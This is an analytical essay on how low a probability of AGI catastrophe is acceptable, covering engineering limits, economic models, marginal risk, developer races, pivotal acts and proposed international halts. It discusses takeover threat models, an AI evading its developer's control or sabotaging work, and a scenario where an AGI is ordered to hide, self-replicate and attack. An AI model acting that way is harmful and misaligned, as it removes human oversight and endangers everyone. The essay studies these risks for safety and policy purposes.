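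Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues think that collective deliberation should ideally set the limit. Air passengers choose to accept the risk of flying, and they get the benefit of the journey. But an AGI that killed a billion people would mostly kill people who had never agreed to run it, some of whom might have had little to gain even if it had worked.

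## How low a probability is low enough

A regulator or developer choosing a limit on the probability of catastrophe could borrow one from engineering, weigh the danger against the good an AGI might do, or compare it with the danger people would face anyway. The resulting limits range from less than one in a trillion per year to 97%, mainly because they depend on different assumptions about whose lives count and what people lose by waiting.

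### Limits borrowed from engineering

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and observe that AI companies did not seem to have set anything comparable. The usual rule in safety engineering is to reduce risks that are neither intolerable nor negligible as far as reasonably practicable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

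We can apply the aviation limit to an AGI in more than one way. If we copy the number, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit allows an AGI that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, about a one in 114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people. For an aircraft carrying 200, the limit allows an expected 200 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. An AGI that might kill all 8 billion people would have to be 40 million times safer to have the same expected death toll, with about a one in 5 trillion chance of catastrophe per year. Copying the number keeps each person as safe as an air passenger, while the stricter limit keeps the expected number of deaths the same. The aviation rule gives no basis for choosing between them, because it wasn't designed for accidents that could kill everyone.

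Even the stricter version might not be strict enough. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period. If harm means the number of deaths, a 1% chance of killing everyone is as bad as killing 80 million people for certain. Many people would disagree, since the survivors of a disaster that killed 80 million could have children, rebuild, and learn from it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity should be to risk extinction, because births can make up for scattered deaths. Humanity could go on indefinitely if each person had a separate 1% chance of dying each year, but it would probably be gone within a century if there were a 1% chance each year of everyone dying together.

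Engineering limits are also useful only if engineers can check whether a design meets them. Nuclear engineers break a disaster down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this method requires a reasonably complete list of the ways a system can fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI that acts in an open-ended environment. So even if everyone agreed on a limit of one in a billion, we would have no established way to tell whether an AGI met it.

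### A small yearly risk over a long time

Even a low yearly risk can add up to a high one. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because avoiding one for n years means surviving each year in turn. A yearly risk of 1% therefore becomes a 63% risk over a century:

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years |
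|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The British nuclear regulator starts to call a risk unacceptable at one in 10,000 per year. A civilisation that faced a yearly risk of destruction that high would probably not survive for 10,000 years. The accumulated risk matters little for a nuclear plant, which closes after a few decades, but it matters a great deal for an AGI that people might never switch off.

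The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant. If it began at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 9.5%, however long people waited. A civilisation can therefore survive a dangerous period if it keeps getting safer.

The formula also assumes that each year carries a new, separate risk of disaster. This might be right for accidents, or for an AGI whose goals could drift as it learned. But if the only doubt is whether training gave the AGI dangerous goals, a 1% risk remains 1% over a century. A developer who quotes a probability should therefore say whether it is a yearly or a one-time risk.

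### What the benefits could justify

Engineering limits leave out what people might gain. Economists have tried to include this by asking how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says plainly that he made the risk figure up. The planner should keep running the AI as long as

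g > δ × v

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With δ = 1% and g = 10%, running the AI for another year has an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so the planner goes ahead.

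As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for additional money. The planner stops running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If the coefficient is 2, utility has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never runs it in either case, because the first year's expected loss of 12% already exceeds the gain.

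Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they launch the AI. With a coefficient of 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise this to only 7.1%, because the ceiling on utility makes most of the extra wealth nearly worthless. But if the AI also halved death rates, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, so they can offset a larger risk of death.

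Growiec and Prettner's planner is usually much more cautious. In one of their scenarios, an AI takes over and either raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year or kills everyone immediately. With a coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, so that each year's welfare counts for 3% less than the previous year's, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper gives this once as 0.0028%, but the calculated probability is 0.0028.) With a coefficient of 1 the limit rises to 45%, and with a coefficient of 2 it falls to about 0.001%.

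The 0.28% is surprisingly far below the 4.9% in Jones, since a lower coefficient should make the planner accept more risk. The difference comes largely from how good each model assumes life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a realistic multiple, and it puts people so close to the ceiling on utility that growth would barely benefit them. If people consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. The approach in Jones seems more reliable here because it relies on evidence about how people trade money against danger.

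The discount rate also matters a great deal. In another scenario, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts *certain* extinction as long as it comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future. Few people would accept this if they thought about who would be alive at the time.

### People alive now and everyone who might live later

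Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrives at much higher numbers by counting only people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence that didn't kill them could keep their death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy whenever

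(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for someone with a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will otherwise die.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most 33%. If average life expectancy were all that mattered, it would also be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years. Nearly everyone would reject that. A shared gamble is at least fairer, because everybody has the same chance of surviving, but someone content with another 40 good years could still reasonably refuse it.

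Most of the paper is about how long to wait before launching, since launching now and never launching are rarely the only options. If people can expect to live another 40 years, about one in 40 dies each year and would miss the benefits if the launch were delayed by a year. With an initial risk of 20%, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile only if safety research lowers the risk to about 18% or less. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Waiting makes most sense when safety improves at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly, and there is little point in waiting if it hardly improves, unless the risk is extreme.

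Critics worried that people would quote these results as a general argument for speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone defending the paper conceded that they would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. They defended studying the view because it might be one part of a more plausible ethics.

Longtermists, who think that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Extinction would also prevent all the future lives possible in the reachable galaxies, while a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion of those lives. If 100,000 years of research could lower the risk from 1% to 0.98%, waiting would be worthwhile by that measure alone, even though everyone now alive would be long dead. If the initial risk is 20%, someone who counts only existing people would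 find a year's delay worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least about two percentage points. A longtermist would accept a reduction roughly a hundred-millionth as large.

However, this assumes that no other catastrophe happens in the meantime. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, ends civilisation, and an AGI would prevent it, a year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the AGI's risk by at least about 0.01 percentage points. This is still a far stricter standard than Bostrom's, but it no longer justifies waiting for 100,000 years.

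Caring about the distant future doesn't always lead to caution in the economic models either. In Jones, the acceptable one-off risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, if the AI doesn't lengthen lives. But if the AI halves death rates, a very low discount rate pushes the acceptable risk above 90%. This is because longer lives, with birth rates unchanged, mean a larger population for the rest of history, and the planner counts everyone in it. The result assumes the AI is available now or never. If people could build a safer one a century later, waiting would lose only a century of longer lives, which is tiny compared with an unlimited future.

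| Calculation | Main assumptions | Highest acceptable one-off risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Utility has a ceiling, and people are already very near it | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Utility has no ceiling | 45% |
| Jones | Utility has a ceiling, and growth rises to 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Jones | The same, but death rates also halve | 29% |
| Jones | Infinite wealth, no longer lives, discount rate near zero | close to 0 |
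| Bostrom | Only existing people count, and survivors live 1,400 years | 97% |
| Bostrom | The same, but survivors live 60 years | 33% |

Anyone who uses one of these figures therefore has to defend its assumptions. The most doubtful one is probably that a refusal today is permanent. If the decision can be revisited, even a person who cares only about people now alive has a reason to wait while safety is improving fast enough.

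### Comparing with the risk that exists anyway

A developer who can't show that a system's total risk is low may still argue that the system adds very little to the danger people already face. This added danger is called marginal risk. If terrorists can already get instructions for a weapon from textbooks and older AIs, a new AI that gives the same instructions may not make an attack much more likely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

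Judging a new system's risk against a baseline makes sense when the baseline stays the same. European transport regulators, for example, require new systems to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers use many different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each new model becomes the baseline for the next, the total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose each generation is 10% riskier than the one before, and everyone considers that a minor increase. After ten generations, the risk will be about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

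Another problem arises when companies judge a system's risk against competitors' models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify deployment partly on the grounds that a model adds only a little risk relative to competitors. If two companies reason this way, each can cite the other's dangerous model as a reason to release its own, although people would be safer if neither released one.

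Marginal risk is also a better guide to misuse than to takeover. A second AI that gives the same weapons advice as the first adds little risk, because a terrorist needs the advice only once. But a second AGI that might take over is a new source of danger. If two AGIs each have an independent 5% chance of taking over, the second raises the total risk from 5% to 9.75%. The increase would be smaller if they shared the same faults. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates marginal risk by comparison with how likely each kind of harm would be without AI, and notes that loss of control has no such baseline, since there is no risk of an AI takeover without AI.

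A stronger version of the argument compares an AGI's risk with that of other disasters it might prevent. If those disasters have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, an AGI that prevented them all would make up for a one-off risk of 1% in about ten years. This is a legitimate reason to accept some risk, unless the AGI wouldn't prevent the disasters or a much safer AGI would be ready within a few years.

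### When the argument for safety might be wrong

All these methods require an estimate of the AGI's risk, and very low estimates are hard to trust. Suppose a developer presents a careful argument that an AGI has only a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that we also have to consider the chance that the argument is wrong. They were writing mainly about particle colliders, but the reasoning is general. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

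P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The total risk is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high as the argument claimed. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer refined the argument until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. To bring it down to about one in a billion, the chance of a mistake would have to be at most one in 10 million, and very few arguments of any kind are that reliable.

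A second argument that was equally reliable and independent would lower the total probability to about one in 100 million. But two arguments can share a weakness, such as the assumption that the AGI behaved naturally during testing.

The 1% is the weakest number in the example, because the developer has to estimate it from evidence other than the argument that has just failed. For colliders, there is reassuring evidence that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at enormous energies for billions of years without destroying them. We have no such record for AGI. Someone who accepted MIRI's pessimistic view might put the risk at 90% if the safety argument failed. If the argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk from its failure would then be about one in 1,100.

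Physicists faced a similar problem while developing the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, which could release enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report in 1946, a year after the first test. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it, and they calculated that the losses would always be greater. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

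Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance, because he considered the reaction impossible. But if we gave the calculation a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and ignition a 1% chance in that case, the total risk would have been about ten in a million. That is more than three times Compton's limit, even though the calculation itself showed no danger.

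The calculation about the atmosphere was right, but another calculation about nuclear weapons was badly wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. Its designers expected it to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released about as much as 15 million tonnes. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little, when in fact it contributed a great deal. They were experts working with well-tested physics, and they had already built similar weapons. Developers of the first AGI would know much less about what they were building, so a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in their safety argument seems optimistic.

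### Estimates, ratings and laws in 2026

Current estimates of the risk are far too imprecise to test whether a system meets a limit of one in a million. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%, but Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%. Hinton calls such numbers a wild guess.

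These people are estimating different things. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. They also make different assumptions about when AGI will arrive and how people will respond. Forecasting contests define their questions more carefully and tend to produce lower numbers. In March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI. However, forecasters face no penalty for wrongly predicting survival, because nobody would be left to score them.

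Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, only about a tenth of those contacted, so the sample may not be typical. They fell into two broad groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make experts more worried, or worried people might be more likely to look them up. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts can evidently disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and still agree that the probability isn't negligible.

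Developers mostly avoid putting numbers on these risks. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk that the model would sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe very low but not negligible. In November it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Without numbers, a reader can't tell how much more dangerous "low" is than "very low", or whether either would satisfy a limit of one in 10,000. A number could mislead if it were little more than a guess, but a range, with the reasons for it, would at least let critics see where they disagreed.

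Most companies base their decisions on what a model can do, so they might require extra safeguards once a model can help someone without training make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think developers should rely mainly on such capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are so unreliable. But they think developers should use an explicit limit on risk to help set those thresholds. Otherwise a company might choose a threshold that suits its plans. They also warn that a strict numerical limit would encourage companies to produce estimates just below it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review that covered Google DeepMind's framework, scored every company below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk that outsiders could verify.

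One remedy is to leave a margin for error. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to set their limits well short of the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, because risk estimates may be less accurate, and safeguards less effective, than expected. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit it.

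Laws specify what counts as a catastrophe more precisely than how probable one is allowed to be. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be involved in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition covers disasters far smaller than one that kills a billion people, including many that humanity could easily survive.

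The definition gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Jackson and colleagues add that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act largely leave open how companies should assess such risks. The European code asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on what those are. If an AGI had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, or 160 times the number in the Californian law. A company could still argue that the risk was too unlikely to be material, and the definition alone wouldn't settle whether it was right.

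## What one safe AGI achieves if others build unsafe ones

A legal limit on risk, however strict, applies to one AGI at a time. If one developer met it and ten others ignored it, people would still be in great danger. The third commenter in the 2021 thread made this point about the coin toss, taking it from the chat the thread was discussing.

### The fourth group

In the chat *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky whether he was so pessimistic mainly for technical or for social reasons. He said technical, but his explanation also depends on how far ahead the leading developer would be. He expected the first developer able to build an AGI to be between three months and two years ahead of the next. He thought aligning an AGI powerful enough to stop everyone else would take longer than that, so a rival would overtake any developer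 who waited until it was safe to go ahead.

He expected DeepMind to build AGI first. China, France or someone else might then immediately steal the code and run it with more computing power. If nobody stole it, another developer would still build AGI in about a year. If that was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. After two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal from one another. Even if the first three groups all resisted making their AGI as powerful as they could, a fourth would go ahead.

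A participant replied that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could decide not to build such a thing. Yudkowsky said he had left out coordination on that scale because he thought it would never happen. He thought that even though nobody wants an AGI that will kill them, many developers would build one anyway, because they found it exciting or profitable and didn't expect it to destroy the world.

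He was mostly pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread. In a preface prompted by the researcher Andrew Critch, he warned that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling. He wrote that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world. He also wanted laboratories to publish less, because each published result helps other groups catch up and leaves the leader less time for alignment.

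His estimate of the lead has held up well, although he was wrong about who would be in front. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so the lead over those is probably not much longer. That lead matters a good deal because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

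How long alignment will take is much harder to estimate. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If Amodei is right, a developer with a one-year lead could come close to making its system safe before anyone caught up, but if Lifland is right, others would catch up first, much as Yudkowsky said.

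### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each build an AGI. One is careful, and its AGI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The other nine AGIs have a 20% chance each. If the risks are independent, we multiply the chances of escaping each one, as with a risk that recurs every year, and the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%

The careful developer can do almost nothing about this by improving its own system:

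| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One AGI has a 1% risk and nine have 20% | 86.7% |
| The careful developer removes its own risk entirely | 86.6% |
| The careful developer becomes careless and its risk rises to 5% | 87.2% |
| The other nine copy some of its methods and halve their risk | 61.6% |
| All ten reach 1% | 9.6% |

The third row shows why competition undermines safety. A developer with careless rivals can correctly argue that cutting a few corners hardly changes the danger to the world. If all ten developers reason this way, none of them has a motive to be careful.

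The 87% figure assumes that the AGIs' risks are independent, but companies that train their AIs in similar ways may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the nine careless AGIs all have the same flaw or all lack it, and the total risk falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.8, or about 21%. An intermediate case might be a 10% chance of a flaw in all nine, plus separate faults that bring each one's risk up to 20%. The total is then about 69%. Shared flaws therefore make it less likely that at least one AGI goes wrong, but far more likely that all nine do, leaving none of them to be relied on to restrain the others. The chance of nine failures at once is about one in 2 million if the risks are independent, and at least one in ten in the intermediate case.

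The total risk falls sharply if the careful developer finishes first and its AGI can prevent the others from running. If prevention always works, the total risk is 1%. If it works nine times in ten, the total is about 10%, nearly all of it from the times when prevention fails. An AGI with a 49% risk, which Yudkowsky's standard allows, would add to the danger if it left the others free to run, but it would still be an improvement on 87% if it reliably stopped them all.

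However, finishing first helps only a careful developer. If each of the ten developers is equally likely to finish first, and the winner stops the rest, the average risk is 18%.

### Racing

So far each developer's risk has been fixed, but rivals can also affect how careful a developer chooses to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a contest between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more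 than differences in safety do.

The paper calculates the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it has also made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

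s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety.

Now suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's, so its probability of success is at most s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader's chance of success is worth s(1 − e) to it. Holding back is better as long as Δ is at least se, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. This limit is close to zero if the two teams are almost equal in capability.

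The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would benefit them. A team without information has to choose one level of safety for all situations, including those in which it is well ahead.

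More information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability but 67% if the teams also know each other's. More teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

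Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. Companies now know more, because they publish benchmark results with every release and each can see roughly how far behind the others are. By this model, they have moved towards the more dangerous end of the table.

This doesn't imply that openness about safety is harmful, because the teams in the model learn only about one another's capabilities, not their precautions. If teams could check that their rivals were being careful, they could agree to be more careful themselves. The paper suggests such agreements as one remedy, along with merging teams and building trust, and warns that secrecy about capabilities can hinder them.

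The model differs from Yudkowsky's account in two important ways. Its teams all know how dangerous their own choices are, whereas he expected the most reckless developers to see no danger. Its race also ends with the first AI, so a careful winner makes everyone safe, but in his account a careful winner still has to worry about the fourth group.

### The most optimistic developer decides

People who mean well can still cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take an action that affects the rest. If each follows their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than they should, because the person who thinks most highly of it decides whether it happens.

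Suppose that running a certain kind of AGI would be a mistake, and ten well-meaning developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they voted and ran it only if a majority agreed, the chance of a mistake would be about one in 7,000. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which each person gives some weight to what the others would do.

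*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, a point the 2016 paper concedes. People who acted without waiting for society's permission have often turned out to be right. This is a good argument about scientific heresies and new businesses, where the world can learn from a failure and carry on, but it is weaker for an action that might kill everyone, because no such failure could appear in the historical record.

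The curse applies just as much to developers who want to save the world. If several are considering using an AGI to stop everyone else, the first to act will probably be the one that most overestimates its AGI's safety.

### Pivotal acts

People at MIRI have called using an AGI in this way a pivotal act, meaning an action that ends the acute risk period. Sabotaging every rival project would not qualify if the rivals rebuilt within two years, because the danger would return. The usual example is an AGI that builds tiny machines to destroy the world's advanced computer chips, though nobody proposes this as an actual plan.

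In 2022, Critch criticised the idea that one laboratory should impose its will on every other developer. He argued that this gives the other developers and their governments a reason to fear the laboratory. They may then race harder or refuse to cooperate, so the plan adds to the danger it is supposed to remove. He accepted that the world might need some way to stop dangerous projects, but thought that many institutions could provide one together. For instance, governments might develop the means to detect and disable rogue AGI projects.

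Defenders at MIRI replied that firefighters don't hold a vote while a building burns, and that acting without everyone's consent is a small wrong compared with letting everyone die. They also asked critics for a concrete alternative. Computers and training methods keep improving, so an ordinary person might one day be able to train a world-destroying AGI at home. Something has to prevent that, and they thought a global ban enforced with existing technology was impossible. Yudkowsky thought Critch's suggestion about governments was unrealistic, though he would have been delighted to see it happen.

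Others answered that by the time someone could build an AGI at home, governments and large companies would have much stronger AIs, and could find the home-made one, cut off its resources and expose its plans. This seems right if defence is about as easy as attack. But if a single engineered virus could kill most people before anyone noticed it, stronger AIs elsewhere might not help.

Critch and his opponents are partly answering different questions. He is right that *announcing* an intention to disable one's rivals is a provocation, but, as his opponents point out, a careful developer's good conduct doesn't restrain anyone else. An AGI able to shut down every computing project on Earth could also put its owners permanently in charge, so the rest of humanity would have to trust the owners as well as the AGI.

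MIRI has since changed its emphasis. In 2025 it wrote that the right people do not need to build superintelligence before the wrong people do, because superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone regardless of who built it.

### Several AGIs under human orders

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that disaster could still follow even if alignment works and many developers have AGIs that do what they are told. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders rather than act on values of their own, partly because this is easier to achieve and partly because the people in charge will like it. If progress is fairly gradual, these AGIs won't be strong enough to stop other projects without a serious risk of war, and their owners may lack the nerve to try. AGIs will then spread to more and more owners.

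Eventually somebody orders an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, improve its own intelligence, and attack when it is ready. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins and can't be punished in a later round. If each owner has a 0.5% chance per year of giving the order, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 4.4% with nine owners and 39% with 100.

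A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, stopping everyone else must be feasible, so a well-meaning developer could have done it earlier. Herd replied that it might be feasible but bloody, which would make decent people hesitate, so the owner who strikes first is likely to be one of the worst. He later decided that the first groups with an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, because the danger would be so obvious to them.

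Herd also lists some ways to avoid this. A few owners with similar values might agree to prevent any more AGIs. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided using them on one another, so a handful of AGIs might be survivable for a while. A coalition's AGIs could watch everybody, perhaps with encryption to protect people's privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible.

His argument assumes that attack is much easier than defence and that an AGI could build an arsenal in secret. If either assumption fails, the owners who cooperate could find a rogue project and stop it. The scenario still exposes a gap in the idea of a safe AGI, because even a machine with a negligible chance of turning against its owner could cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its owner asked.

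### An international halt

Nobody needs to disable rival projects if governments have already closed them. MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch" that would let governments halt advanced AI development quickly if they decided to. Governments would have to identify everyone involved, track the specialised chips, and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI argues that a smaller halt would fail because, as Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, if only cautious projects stop, the others carry on.

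In late 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone could use to train an AI and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track chips and check how they were used. Existing AI services could continue. The researchers admitted that the political will for the agreement didn't exist, and that better training methods could undermine a cap on computation.

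The AI Futures Project has a plan for a temporary pause by the United States and China. Semafor's *View* said the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Lifland would have the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

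Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. But he does want to slow down, and to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the objection about China applies only to a pause that excludes China, so Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's case against that pause would depend on his other two reasons, and his essay doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely.

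Even an imperfect halt can be worth having. In the example of ten developers, a treaty that stopped everyone except one careless cheat would cut the total risk from 87% to 20%. But the cheat might become more reckless, because working in secret would free it from outside scrutiny, and with its competitors gone it could hope to win everything. Verifying compliance is therefore more important than the wording of the treaty.

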